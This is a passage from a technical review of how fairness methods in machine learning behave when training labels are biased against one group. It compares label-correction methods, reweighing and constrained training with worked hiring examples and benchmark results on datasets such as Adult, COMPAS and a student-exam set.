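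The assumed bias differs from random flips. The next table compares the two when both turn a true chance of 80% into a recorded chance of 40%:

| True chance of being qualified | Recorded, half of positives flipped at random | Recorded, odds divided by 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 50% | 94% |
| 80% | 40% | 40% |
| 20% | 10% | 4% |

Under Jiang and Nachum's model, recruiters nearly always recognise outstanding members of B and misjudge mainly borderline ones. This may be more realistic than random flips, but the model assumes that the correct labels satisfy the fairness criterion. If base rates really differ, enforcing demographic parity makes the algorithm treat accurate labels as biased. The exact constraints for equal opportunity and equalized odds depend on the unknown true labels, so the algorithm has to approximate those constraints.

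One of their experiments tested reweighing against true labels. They changed 20% of the training labels in MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, to "2" and required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. Accuracy was 88.2% with no constraint, 94.1% with a conventional constrained method and 96.2% with reweighing, compared with 97.9% for training on the true labels. The constraint used the true base rate, which an employer with biased records would not have.

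Jiang and Nachum also argue that reweighing is legally safer than changing labels, since a court might regard changed labels as falsified data.

### Correcting the labels

*Fair-OBNC* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2024) changes the recorded labels. It trains a collection of classifiers on them and lists the people whose labels differ from most of the classifiers' predictions, starting with the clearest disagreements. It then works down the list, flipping a label only if that moves the share of positive labels in the person's group towards the overall share.

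In the 900-person example, 42% of applicants are recorded as qualified, so full parity requires 50 more positives in B and 50 fewer in A. If the classifiers ignore group membership, their predictions contradict the negative labels on strong files and the positive labels on weak ones. The method then flips 50 of B's strong files to positive, of which about 33 are correct changes, and 50 of A's weak files to negative, all of which are wrong. The number of wrong labels rises from 75 to about 108. Yet a classifier trained on the new labels selects exactly the strong files in both groups, because the changes make the majority label correct for each kind of file.

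Oliveira e Silva and colleagues tested Fair-OBNC on bank account applications, about 1% of which were fraudulent. They first made the two age groups statistically identical, then added errors to one group's labels. When they flipped 20% of that group's negative labels, about 90% of all labels remained correct. Fair-OBNC raised this to 92.4%, while the method it builds on, which ignores fairness, lowered it to 81.3%. When they labeled 20% of the group's frauds as legitimate, 19% were still mislabeled after the correction. One-sided errors among rare positives are thus hard to repair this way. The test also guaranteed that parity was the right target, because it made the groups identical.

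*GFLC* also builds a network linking each person to those with the most similar features, and combines it with the classifier's confidence and a reward for parity. On the same data, it reports a better trade-off between accuracy and fairness than Fair-OBNC, especially when noise is high. However, comparing similar people is unreliable when recruiters have misjudged all of them in the same way.

### Errors that depend on features

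Using a single flip rate for a whole group can also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose, as before, that recruiters overlook 80% of B's qualified foreign graduates and none of its domestic ones, so that the average flip rate is 40%. A correction that applies 40% to everyone in B still rejects every foreign graduate, because even one who is certain to be qualified gets an estimated chance of only 33%. It also lowers the cut-off for domestic graduates from a true chance of 50% to 30%, even though recruiters judged them correctly.

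*GFLC* describes two approaches to label errors. Wu and colleagues (2022) rewrote the loss and the fairness measures to account for flip rates that vary with features. For a causal definition of fairness, they modelled the label errors together with the causes of the outcome. Tjandra and Wiens (2023) designed their method for health data, where an expert can check a small share of the labels. The method learns the pattern of errors from these checks and uses it to weight the full dataset.

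A developer with a specific theory of how the label errors arise can build it into the model. *ProbLog4Fairness* (Adriaensen, Van Praet and colleagues, 2025) does this with ProbLog, a programming language for logical rules that hold with given probabilities. For example, the rules might be that an applicant is recorded as qualified if truly qualified and not overlooked, and that recruiters overlook qualified members of B with probability 0.5. A neural network predicts the chance q that someone is truly qualified. The program then uses the flip rates ε+ and ε− to convert q into the chance of a positive record, (1 − ε+ − ε−)q + ε−, which training compares with the recorded label. In B, 40% of strong files are recorded as qualified, so the network learns the correct value, q = 80%. The method needs no fairness constraint, so it can preserve a real difference in base rates.

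The method needs the right bias probabilities, either from outside knowledge or from a sample with both biased and correct labels. In a simulation with a true bias probability of 0.3, accuracy was highest when the method used 0.3 and fell only slightly for nearby values.

Adriaensen and colleagues also used the *ABCFair* benchmark's data on 856 students, in which people's guesses about exam results were biased against boys. When given the known bias rates, their classifier predicted the actual results better than the other fairness methods they tried. Models that left out some kinds of error did even better, perhaps because few students had failed and the rates for them were unreliable.

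They also studied celebrity photographs with unreliable labels for whether the mouth was slightly open. The program let the error rate depend on whether the person was smiling, whether the person had high cheekbones and whether the picture was blurry. Using all three factors worked better than using any one.

### The identification problem

The flip rates have to come from somewhere because biased labels and a real difference between groups can produce identical data. If only positives flip, the recorded chance of being qualified is 1 − ν times the true chance, and the data show only the recorded one. In the 900-person example, there are at least two explanations for B's records:

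| | Recorded chance | True chance if ν = 0.5 | True chance if ν = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, strong files | 40% | 80% | 40% |
| B, weak files | 10% | 20% | 10% |

Many combinations of bias probabilities and classifier would fit the records equally well, and neither more records of the same kind nor a better algorithm would show which is correct. Adriaensen and colleagues therefore do not try to learn the two together. The data do limit ν to at most 0.6, because a higher value would mean that more than 100% of B's strong files were qualified. If the employer knew that a certain kind of applicant was always qualified, it could work out ν from the share of those applicants recorded as qualified.

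Each method makes an assumption that settles the question:

| Method | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Surrogate loss, ProbLog4Fairness | The supplied flip rates are right |
| Confident learning | The preliminary classifier's confident predictions are right |
| Jiang and Nachum | The true labels satisfy the fairness criterion |
| Fair-OBNC | The groups' base rates are equal, or nearly so |

In the example, correcting for label bias prevents 90 errors if ν is 0.5 and causes 30 if the labels were right. An employer who considers only these two possibilities and weighs all errors equally should make the correction if the chance of label bias is above one in four.

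Checking a small sample of the labels can work better than any of these assumptions. If ν is 0.5, a third of the members of B recorded as unqualified are actually qualified. The chance of finding no mistakes in a random sample of 20 of them would then be below one in a thousand, so someone who found none could almost rule out a ν of 0.5. Reassessing 100 would usually be enough to estimate ν to within seven percentage points.

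An employer can check its labels by interviewing rejected applicants again, and a hospital can do so by reviewing patients' charts. Courts cannot check arrest data this way, because no record shows which of the people never arrested had committed an offence. The developer of a risk score can therefore only try a range of flip rates, as Fogliato and colleagues did in their audit, and see which conclusions hold at every rate.

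## Comparisons under injected label bias

Most of the experiments described so far tested only one family of methods, and each experiment used its own data and noise, so their results are hard to compare. Sharma and colleagues tested nine methods in the same way. Following Blum and Stangl's model, they flipped a share ν of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels to negative and left the test labels unchanged. They raised ν from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1.

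### Nine methods on the same biased data

| Method | Stage | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Before training | Weights each combination of group and label as if the two were independent |
| Jiang and Nachum's method | Before training | Adjusts the weights and retrains until the classifier is fair |
| Exponentiated gradient | During training | Returns a randomised mixture of classifiers |
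| Grid search | During training | Returns one deterministic classifier |
| Prejudice remover | During training | Penalises mutual information between prediction and group |
| Kearns and colleagues' method | During training | Holds many subgroups to the same rate |
| Reject option | After training | Changes uncertain predictions to narrow the gap in selection rates |
| Equalized odds post-processing | After training | Changes some predictions at random until error rates match |
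| Calibrated equalized odds | After training | Narrows gaps in error rates while keeping predicted probabilities calibrated |

Sharma and colleagues used the Adult, Bank marketing, COMPAS and German credit datasets and a synthetic dataset with 100 features. The underlying classifier was either logistic regression or a linear support vector machine whose scores they converted to probabilities. Kearns and colleagues' method and the prejudice remover worked only with logistic regression. Sharma and colleagues ran every setting five times. In separate tests, they deleted some of the disadvantaged group's positive and negative examples, using 100 combinations of deletion rates. Their main measure of unfairness was the average of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

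Reweighing, Jiang and Nachum's method and exponentiated gradient were stable on every dataset, with error and unfairness that changed little as the bias grew. Many of the other methods gave up some accuracy for fairness at low bias, but became both less accurate and less fair than a logistic regression trained on the original labels as the bias increased. Grid search was very unstable, and the prejudice remover's results on COMPAS fell outside the limits of the plots. Plain logistic regression trained on the biased labels was fairly stable and often fairer than the methods designed to be fair.

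Stability alone does not make a classifier useful. One that predicts a low income for everyone in the Adult data is perfectly stable, with an error rate of about 24% and no unfairness at any ν. The results also depend on which methods were compared. Sharma and colleagues left out some of the toolkit's methods because they were extremely sensitive to their settings or took too much computing power, and they did not test the linear constraints of Zafar or Donini and colleagues.

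The label-bias results appear only as scatter plots, with no table of error or unfairness at each ν. The tables of averages cover the 100 combinations of deleted examples. Those averages support the same three methods, but a method that handles missing people well can still fail on wrong labels.

The paper's theorems also concern missing examples. Let α be the size of the smallest combination of group and label divided by the size of the largest. With enough data, the average loss of the reweighing classifier on the original distribution is at most 16/α³ times the lowest possible loss. In the Adult data, high-earning women are about 3.6% of people and low-earning men about 47%, so α is 0.078 and the multiplier is about 34,000. Even if all four combinations were equally common, the multiplier would be 16, and the bound would limit the error rate only if the lowest possible error rate were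 below about 6%. The proof also assumes that removing examples doesn't change the distribution of features within each combination. Label flips break this assumption because they put qualified people among group B's recorded negatives.

### Why a method can be stable without recovering the right rule

Exponentiated gradient's stability is surprising because Sharma and colleagues trained it under equalized odds. Blum and Stangl proved that this constraint cannot recover the Bayes-optimal rule once any labels are flipped. The 900 applicants from earlier show how both findings can hold. Each cell gives the number of errors on clean labels, then the unfairness in percentage points by Sharma and colleagues' measure:

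| ν | No constraint | Reweighing | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 180, 0 | 180, 0 | 180, 0 |
| 0.3 | 180, 0 | 180, 0 | 222, 7 |
| 0.5 | 270, 50 | 180, 0 | 240, 10 |
| 0.7 | 270, 50 | 180, 0 | 254, 12 |
| 0.9 | 270, 50 | 270, 50 | 450, 0 |

Unconstrained training switches from the correct rule to rejecting all of B when ν passes 0.375. Under equalized odds, the best randomised rule is worse than the correct one from the start, but it changes gradually as ν increases. At ν = 0.9 it rejects everyone, which fully satisfies equalized odds.

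Reweighing fails at the top of the range because the toolkit's version differs from the one in Blum and Stangl's proof. The proof's version gives group B the same ratio of positives to negatives as group A. The toolkit's version gives both groups the ratio in the combined data, which the flipped labels have lowered, and in this example it stops working when ν reaches about 0.79.

The damage under equalized odds depends on w0, the share of B's recorded negatives that are truly positive. About 11% of women in the Adult data are high earners, so flipping half of their positive labels makes w0 only 6%, and flipping 90% makes it 10%. Among Black defendants in COMPAS, about 48% have the favourable label, and the same flips make w0 31% and 45%. But classifiers are not very accurate on COMPAS. If a classifier's true positive rate is 30 points above its false positive rate, a w0 of 31% distorts the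 measured false positive rate by only about 9 points. This may be why equalized odds did little visible harm, even though it must fail in theory. Liao and Naghizadeh flipped only high-earning women's labels on Adult and found a small slope for equalized odds, which fits this explanation.

Sharma and colleagues point to another benchmark in which reweighing and exponentiated gradient stayed stable when the recorded group attribute was noisy. Both methods work by changing the weights of training examples. Grid search does too, so weighting alone cannot explain their stability.

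### Why the prejudice remover was unstable

The prejudice remover was unstable even though its penalty contains no labels. One possible explanation is that the penalty targets demographic parity, while the main plots show equalized odds. The prejudice remover also did badly on average demographic parity, but those averages come from the tests with missing examples, so they may not rule this out.

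Demographic parity can fail when people are missing from the training data, as Blum and Stangl's counterexample showed, and the resulting gap in selection rates on complete test data can be large. Suppose half of B's 1,000 members are qualified, a classifier can identify them perfectly, and 90% of the qualified members are missing from the training data. To select half of the 550 people who remain, the classifier must accept all 50 qualified people and 225 of the 500 unqualified ones. On complete test data, the same rule accepts 725 of B's 1,000 members. If the classifier selects half of A, the gap is 22.5 percentage points, even though it satisfied parity in training. Flipping labels removes nobody from the data, so the poor averages are little evidence of what the penalty does under label bias.

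The penalty's strength and form offer a more direct explanation. Take the earlier example of 600 applicants in A and 300 in B, whose true chances of being qualified are spread evenly from 0 to 1 in both groups. The next table gives the percentages of A and B that three models select. The first has no penalty, shares its weights between the groups and cannot tell them apart. The other two are prejudice removers with separate weights for each group:

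| ν | Shared model, no penalty | Prejudice remover, κ = 1 | Prejudice remover, κ without limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 | 50, 50 |
| 0.4 | 42, 42 | 46, 30 | 41, 45 |
| 0.7 | 35, 35 | 43, 0 | 36, 27 |
| 0.9 | 29, 29 | 41, 0 | 32, 0 |

With κ = 1, the toolkit's default, the penalty is too weak to offset heavy bias. Even an unlimited penalty fails at ν = 0.9. It makes the average predicted probability 38% in both groups, but B's predictions all lie between 30% and 45%, so none reaches the 50% cut-off. The prejudice index is then zero, yet the model selects a third of A and nobody from B.

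The shared model has no gap because it pools the two groups' labels. A plain logistic regression can therefore look fairer than a prejudice remover with separate weights.

The local minima mentioned earlier could also be the cause, or the toolkit's code may work poorly on these datasets. Some fair methods were less fair than logistic regression even before Sharma and colleagues injected any bias, which they attribute to how they prepared the data. To separate these explanations, a researcher could vary κ, restart the search from several points, use a second implementation and report the groups' average probabilities alongside their selection rates.

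### Grid search and the amount of data

Sharma and colleagues suggest that randomness may protect a classifier against biased data, since exponentiated gradient was stable and grid search, its deterministic counterpart, was not. But the two methods may have had different constraints, because the paper lists four methods as optimised for equalized odds and grid search is not among them. With two groups, equalized odds also requires a two-dimensional grid, and a coarse grid may miss the useful weights. Grid search also uses the biased labels to choose its final classifier, so a small change in ν can lead it to choose a different one.

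In *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) tested grid search with equalized odds on synthetic data with three features, a minority of 20%, and a best rule that is wrong for 40% of people in each group. They deleted some of the minority's positive examples, trained a logistic regression with separate weights for each group, and measured how often it agreed with the best rule. In theory, the two should always agree.

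| Training examples | Average agreement with the best rule |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

With 300 examples and 90% of the minority's positives missing, agreement within the minority was only about 64%. With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model did better when 20% or fewer of those positives were missing. Grid search can therefore approach the right answer when the theory's assumptions hold, but even this simple seven-parameter model needed tens of thousands of examples. German credit has only 1,000 people and COMPAS about 6,000, so sampling error may explain some of the instability in Sharma and colleagues' results.

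In the label-bias test, which used the largest sample, Akpinar and colleagues kept 40% noise in the majority's labels and varied the minority's noise from 0 to 45%. For most of that range, the minority had cleaner labels than the majority, unlike in the hiring example. Agreement within the minority fell as its noise moved away from 40%.

Equalized odds explains this unexpected result. Measured against the majority's noisy labels, the best rule has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 40%. If the minority's labels are all correct, its rates there are 100% and 0%. No classifier can reach 100% and 0% on the majority's noisy labels, so a strict constraint makes the learner misclassify 40% of the minority. A variant that changed the noise only among the minority's positives gave a similar result. Neither version adds one-sided label flips to otherwise equal noise, so neither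 directly tests the bias that Sharma and colleagues injected.

Results were worse when base rates were unequal. In another test, the best rule selected 80% of the majority and 50% of the minority, and 40% of the minority's positives were missing. The constrained classifier agreed with the best rule on only 42% of the minority, which is worse than random guessing. Base rates often differ between groups in real datasets, including Adult.

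Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026), in *Where to Intervene?*, found the same contrast between the two reductions algorithms with a different kind of corruption. They trained classifiers on differentially private synthetic data, artificial records with enough random noise to hide any one person's contribution. The benchmark covered four data sources, three types of classifier, twelve levels of privacy and 20 random seeds. Exponentiated gradient reduced disparities modestly but consistently, and its accuracy stayed close to that of training without a fairness method. Grid search gave almost the same results as using no fairness method. Tuning both algorithms improved some results but did not change the overall ranking.

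The best methods in that benchmark adjusted predictions after training. In 79% of paired comparisons, the better of reject option and equalized odds post-processing balanced fairness and performance better than the better reductions algorithm. In the main tests, these methods could use real records to adjust their predictions. An employer with biased labels would have no such records, although the result also held when the adjustment used privacy-protected data. The noise was not designed to favour one group's labels, and the benchmark included no fairness penalty. Parikh and colleagues' study of image segmentation, also from 2026, tests penalties but no reductions algorithm.

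### How much label bias harms ordinary training

A fairness method has more to correct on some datasets than on others. Ceccon and colleagues measured this by training ordinary classifiers, with no fairness method, on data with flipped labels or missing people. They ran each test ten times. The next table gives the gap in true positive rates in percentage points, for logistic regression on the first six rows and neural networks on the medical images. The last column shows how well a model can guess group membership from the other features, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect:

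| Data and group | Original labels | 20% of positives flipped | 80% of positives flipped | Disadvantaged group removed | Ease of guessing group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, gender | 8 | 21 | 52 | 21 | 0.93 |
| Adult, marital status | 36 | 43 | 62 | 29 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS, race | 17 | 21 | 21 | 16 | 0.69 |
| Violent crime rates, race | 33 | 39 | 62 | 28 | 0.98 |
| Employment, race | 5 | 5 | 8 | 5 | 0.68 |
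| German credit, age | 7 | 10 | 22 | 6 | 0.79 |
| Chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 9 | 40 | 6 | 1.00 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 16 | 21 | 11 | 0.89 |

Removing all records of the disadvantaged group, B, from the training data usually changed the gap by a few points, while flipping most of B's positive labels often widened it by 20 points or more. A model trained without B applies what it learned about A, which works reasonably well if the features mean similar things in both groups. A model trained on the biased records underestimates how qualified members of B are.

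Ceccon and colleagues conclude that leaving a group out can be better for it than including it with slightly biased labels. When they flipped 20% of the group's positive labels, removing the group narrowed the gap in six of the eight rows. But the evidence for any single dataset is weak, because the improvement was larger than its standard deviation only for marital status (13 points versus 6). A developer who trained only one model on each version of the data could easily see the opposite.

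The last column helps explain why plain logistic regression appeared stable despite these results. The models did not use group membership directly, but where other features revealed it, as in Adult, they learned to reject the group with the biased labels. The wrong labels lowered the true positive rate in both groups where membership was hard to guess, as in COMPAS, which keeps the gap small but harms more people. With all of the Black defendants' favourable labels flipped, the gap on COMPAS was 15 points, slightly smaller than with the original labels.

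Sharma and colleagues present COMPAS in more detail than any other dataset, which may make logistic regression look safer than it is. Their measure also gives the gap in true positive rates only half weight, so Adult's 52-point gap would contribute 26 points.

On Adult, removing the features that best revealed group membership weakened the effect of label bias. Zafar and colleagues' covariance constraint relies on the same mechanism, as the postcode example showed. It should therefore help most on datasets with strong proxies, but Ceccon and colleagues did not include it in these tests.

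### Other errors in the data

Islam, Fariha and colleagues (2021), in *Through the Data Management Lens*, offer some of the only evidence on linear constraints under corrupted training data. They compared 18 versions of 13 fairness methods, including Zafar and colleagues' constraints. Their main comparison omits the reductions approach, which they say offers weaker guarantees, and the prejudice remover, which they call empirically inferior. For the robustness test, they corrupted the COMPAS records of 50% of African-Americans and 10% of other defendants in three ways:

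- They swapped age with the number of prior convictions.
- They rescaled prior convictions and added noise to age.
- They deleted race and the reoffending label, then filled the gaps with standard software.

The main results show, for each method, the corruption that most harmed its balance of accuracy and fairness. Methods that changed the data or the training usually lost 5 to 10% of their accuracy. Zafar and colleagues' parity constraint lost only 2 to 4%, though it had already lost more accuracy than most. Fairness scores usually stayed within 5% of their original level for methods that target selection rates, but fell 8 to 20% for those that target error rates.

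This agrees with the theory that parity is safer because it needs no labels. But only the third corruption changed any labels, and it also changed the recorded race. Filling a gap with a typical value also creates errors whose direction depends on the software, with no deliberate bias against one group. So the experiment is better evidence about messy records in general than about recruiters who overlook qualified members of B.

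It also appears to conflict with Sharma and colleagues' finding that exponentiated gradient was stable under equalized odds. The type of error may explain the difference. Flipping B's positive labels leaves its measured true positive rate correct on average, whereas swapping age and prior convictions changes what the model learns about everyone affected.

### The families compared

In the table below, the theory assumes that only B's positive labels flip, at random.

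| Family | Where labels enter | Theory | Experiments | Missing evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponentiated gradient | The loss, and the constraint except under parity | Equal opportunity and parity can recover the best rule if base rates are equal; equalized odds cannot | Stable in Sharma and colleagues' tests under equalized odds | Error and unfairness at each ν for every constraint, on several datasets |
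| Grid search | As above, plus the choice of final classifier | As above, where a deterministic rule is enough | Very unstable in Sharma and colleagues' tests; close to the best rule with 30,000 examples and missing positives in Akpinar and colleagues' | A comparison with exponentiated gradient using the same constraint and a fine grid |
| Prejudice remover | The loss only | A strong penalty can correct moderate bias if base rates are equal, but can fail when ν is high | Unstable in Sharma and colleagues' tests | Tests with a tuned κ, several starting points and a second implementation |
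| Penalties on error rates | The loss and the penalty | A false negative penalty stays correct on average; a false positive penalty does not | Mixed results in image segmentation | Tests on hiring, lending or similar data |
| Linear constraints | The loss, and the constraint if it targets error rates | A covariance constraint can neutralise proxies; an equal opportunity constraint stays correct on average | The parity version lost little extra accuracy in Islam and colleagues' tests, mostly with errors in features | Logistic regression and support vector machines on the same one-sided flips, with and without each constraint |
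| Methods that model label errors | The loss, constraint, weights or labels, after correction | Correct if the flip rates or other assumptions are right | Jiang and Nachum's method was stable in Sharma and colleagues' tests; Wang and colleagues' corrections usually narrowed gaps but sometimes cost accuracy | Tests with realistic errors in the assumed flip rates |

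## Tests against correct labels and the problem of tuning without them

Sharma and colleagues flipped labels at random, as in most experiments on one-sided bias. Real decision-makers probably misjudge some kinds of people more often than others, and a method that withstands random flips may fail on errors that follow a pattern. A more realistic test needs two labels for each person, one from a biased judgement and one from a better source, but few datasets have both. Without such a dataset, a developer also has to choose a method's settings using the biased labels.

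### Two labels for each student

Lenders and Calders (2023), in *Real-life performance of fairness interventions*, built such a dataset from the records of 856 high school students. The better label is whether a student passed an exam. For the biased label, they asked people to guess the results from short profiles. *Targeted Approaches Against Discrimination* (Lenders, 2024) describes the procedure. Each participant read eight profiles with details such as study time and alcohol consumption, ranked the students and predicted their grades. Some participants first saw examples or statistics suggesting that boys do worse at school. Lenders then marked the two lowest-ranked students in each set of eight as failing and the two highest as passing. In a pilot study, participants had predicted lower grades for some profiles when the student was described as a boy.

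| | Girls | Boys |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 428 | 428 |
| Passed the exam | 361 (84%) | 346 (81%) |
| Labeled as passing | 324 (76%) | 248 (58%) |
| Passed but labeled as failing | 54 | 105 |
| Failed but labeled as passing | 17 | 7 |

The flip rate for positives, ε+, is 0.30 for boys and 0.15 for girls, and the flip rate for negatives, ε−, is 0.09 for boys and 0.25 for girls. Both groups have errors in both directions, whereas Blum and Stangl's model assumes that one group's labels are correct.

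The errors also follow the features. Lenders reports how many students who studied for less than two hours passed but got a failing label, which allows this breakdown:

| | Students | Passed but labeled as failing |
|---|---|---|
| Boys, under two hours | 184 | 66 (36%) |
| Girls, under two hours | 88 | 28 (32%) |
| Boys, two hours or more | 244 | 39 (16%) |
| Girls, two hours or more | 340 | 26 (8%) |

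Participants underestimated students of both sexes who studied little, and twice as many boys as girls studied little. If boys had studied as much as girls, with the same error rate at each level of study, the gap between the sexes would have shrunk by more than a third. Correcting the labels with one flip rate for all boys would therefore undercorrect for those who studied least and overcorrect for the rest.

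### How the rankings changed

Lenders trained several methods on the participants' labels and scored them on both those labels and the exam results. Two of them, exponentiated gradient and the meta-fair algorithm, were in-processing methods that aimed for demographic parity. The meta-fair algorithm looks for the most accurate classifier that satisfies a fairness constraint. Exponentiated gradient balanced accuracy and fairness well on the participants' labels. On the exam results, it narrowed the gap in pass rates but was less accurate than training with no fairness method. Massaging, which changes the labels of borderline cases before training, showed the same reversal. The meta-fair algorithm was acceptably accurate but left a large gap.

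Lenders calls equal pass rates of this kind window dressing, because the extra boys who pass may not be the ones who deserve to. However, the results appear only in a plot, and the text contradicts itself by also describing training without a fairness method as the least accurate option. The methods ran with their toolkit's default settings, so tuning might have changed their ranking.

Defrance and colleagues used the same students to test five in-processing methods: the prejudice remover, exponentiated gradient, two newer penalties, and an adversarial method that tries to hide group membership in the features it learns. They ran each method at five levels of fairness. Greater fairness raised accuracy only on the exam results. Methods with a better trade-off between fairness and accuracy on the guesses tended to do worse on the exam results.

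The high pass rate may explain much of this. A rule that passes everyone is 82.6% accurate on the exam results and has no gap between boys and girls, while the participants' labels are only 78.6% accurate. The effect of a fairness constraint on accuracy depends on how the classifier satisfies it. Reaching parity by passing more boys will usually raise accuracy, because four in five boys passed the exam, while reaching it by failing more girls will usually lower accuracy.

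This evidence is also limited because all three studies, including the one by Adriaensen and colleagues, use the same small dataset of 856 students. With that many students, an accuracy of about 80% has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points.

### When fairness and accuracy rise together

Simulations can supply any number of correct labels. In *Unlocking Fairness*, Wick, Panda and Tristan (2019) generated correct labels that did not depend on group membership and then biased them. In one simulation based on COMPAS, they compared classifiers that differed only in how strongly training enforced fairness. The fairer classifiers were less accurate on the biased labels but more accurate on the correct ones.

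Their penalty is the squared difference between the groups' average predicted probabilities. Like the prejudice remover's penalty, it needs no labels, so they could also compute it on people without recorded outcomes. They warn that enforcing parity could reduce accuracy if the groups really differ.

Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024), in *How to be fair?*, explain the pattern by noting that label flips do not change a classifier's selection rates, as described earlier. If the correct labels have equal base rates, a model that predicts their true probabilities also has equal group averages on the biased data, so the penalty does not affect it.

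Parity fails when people are missing from the training data, as in Blum and Stangl's counterexample. Wick and colleagues avoided this by computing the penalty on an unbiased sample of unlabeled people. An employer could do the same with unlabeled applications if those applications fairly represented all applicants.

Favier and colleagues go further and say that any model minimising the gap will approach the fair distribution when only labels are biased. This is too strong, because many different classifiers have no gap and not all of them are close to the fair distribution. In the earlier example of foreign degrees, the prejudice remover nearly equalised selection rates while rejecting everyone the recruiters had overlooked.

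They also show how to test whether random flips and equal base rates could have produced a set of records. One of their invented datasets has these positive labels:

| Degree | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Bachelor's | 0 of 10 | 0 of 20 |
| Master's | 24 of 32 (75%) | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| Doctorate | 21 of 21 (100%) | 6 of 9 (67%) |
| All | 45 of 63 (71%) | 10 of 37 (27%) |

This argument assumes that ε+ + ε− < 1 and treats the percentages as exact. Random flips among the men would have left some negative labels among those with doctorates or some positive labels among those with bachelor's degrees. The data contain neither, so the men's labels are correct and their true base rate is 71%. Two thirds of the women with doctorates have positive labels, so at most a third of the women whose correct label is positive can have had it flipped. The women's true base rate is therefore at most 15 in 37,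 or 41%, so the two base rates cannot be equal under this model.

A different assumption, that a third of the women's positives were flipped, fits perfectly. Under this assumption, men and women with the same degree have the same chance of a positive label. Demographic parity would then overcorrect, and accuracy on the correct labels could fall as measured fairness rose. The test is hard to use on real data because few groups of people have labels that are all positive or all negative. It also assumes that errors do not depend on features, but in the student data they do.

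In simulations with equal base rates, Favier and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing worked best against label bias but had trouble when people were missing from the data. Reweighing did poorly on both. They argue that reweighing is designed for missing people, since it multiplies the odds of a positive label, whereas flips multiply the probability. Blum and Stangl's proof that reweighing recovers from flips can still hold, because a classifier needs only the right cut-off, not the right probability for everyone. With ν = 0.4, ordinary training selects members of group B only if their true chance of being qualified exceeds 83%. Blum and Stangl's version of reweighing lowers this cut-off to exactly 50% if half of B is qualified, and to 56% if 30% is.

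### Choosing a setting on biased validation data

Developers usually choose the penalty strength κ or the tolerance d by trying several values and comparing the results on validation data. If the same recruiters labeled the validation data, settings that reproduce their mistakes score better.

Suppose an employer has 1,000 validation applicants, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Half of A and 40% of B are qualified. A's labels are correct, but recruiters have recorded 32 of B's 80 qualified applicants as unqualified (ν = 0.4). The employer trains one classifier with a loose equal opportunity constraint and one with a strict constraint:

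| | Loose | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| A, qualified and selected | 306 of 400 | 300 of 400 |
| A, unqualified and selected | 60 of 400 | 56 of 400 |
| B, qualified and selected | 35 of 80 | 60 of 80 |
| B, unqualified and selected | 5 of 120 | 20 of 120 |
| Accuracy on clean labels | 79.6% | 80.4% |
| Accuracy on recorded labels | 80.0% | 78.8% |

The strict classifier is fairer and more accurate, but the employer picks the loose one because the strict one appears 1.2 percentage points less accurate on the validation data. The main cause of this apparent loss is 40 members of B whom only the strict classifier selects. Of these, 25 are qualified, but only 15 have a positive label, so 25 of the 40 selections count as mistakes in the validation data.

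In general, validation accuracy falls when the employer selects members of B whose true chance of being qualified is between 50% and 1/[2(1 − ν)], which is 83% here. A larger validation set would only make the employer more confident in the wrong choice.

One alternative is to fix the largest acceptable gap and then choose the most accurate setting within it. Defrance and colleagues compare methods this way on census data that have only one set of labels. In the example, the random flips leave the recorded true positive rates correct, at 44% or 75% for B, so with a limit of five percentage points the employer would choose the strict classifier. The rule does not specify what the limit should be, and it fails if the label errors also distort the measured gap. Biased labels can also affect the choice of settings other than fairness. Defrance and colleagues chose their networks' size and learning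 rate by validation performance with no fairness method, a common procedure that can favour models that fit the bias well.

### Relabeling a small sample

The employer could check some labels, as FR-Train's developers did with their small clean dataset. Checking a random sample would waste most of the effort, because the two classifiers agree on 950 of the 1,000 applicants. If the employer trusts A's labels and B's positive ones, it needs to check only 25 files, those of the B applicants on whom the classifiers disagree and whom recruiters recorded as unqualified. Each one that turns out to be qualified removes an error from the strict classifier and adds one to the loose classifier. The strict classifier starts with 12 more errors than the loose one, so it ends with fewer if more than six of the 25 are qualified, and in the example ten are.

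These checks show which classifier did better on this validation set, but not which would do better on future applicants. Of the 50 people on whom the classifiers disagree, the strict one is right on 29 and the loose one on 21, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A reliable comparison would need about 300 disputed cases, which at the same proportions would require 6,000 applicants and 150 checks.

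The new labels must also come from better evidence. A second recruiter who reads the same file may share the first recruiter's prejudices, just as many participants in Lenders' experiment shared a low opinion of students who studied little. An interview, a work trial or an exam costs more but can provide information missing from the file.

Parikh and colleagues audit image outlines by using confident learning to find pixels that may be mislabeled. For each group, they report how common these pixels are and whether the outlines tend to be too large or too small. A similar audit of hiring records could indicate which group's negative labels to check first. They caution that, without verified labels, the flagged pixels may reflect the model's own errors.

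### Sensitivity analysis

Employers who cannot check any labels can calculate how high the error rate would have to be to change their decision. In the example, 15 of the disputed members of B have positive labels. If recruiters flipped labels at random, more than six of the 25 with negative labels are expected to be qualified once ν exceeds 29%. The employer then only needs to judge whether ν is above 29%.

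Fairness is harder to pin down if the errors may follow the features. Fogliato and colleagues derived limits for this case in the work behind their audit of COMPAS. Suppose a group has n recorded positives, s of whom the classifier selects, and h hidden positives whom the records list as negative. Then:

s/(n + h) ≤ TPR ≤ (s + h)/(n + h)

The classifier reaches the lower limit if it rejects all the hidden positives and the upper limit if it selects them all, which requires it to select at least h recorded negatives. For the strict classifier, n = 48 and s = 36 in group B:

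| Hidden positives in B | ν | Lowest TPR | TPR if flips are random | Highest TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 16 | 25% | 56% | 75% | 81% |
| 32 | 40% | 45% | 75% | 85% |

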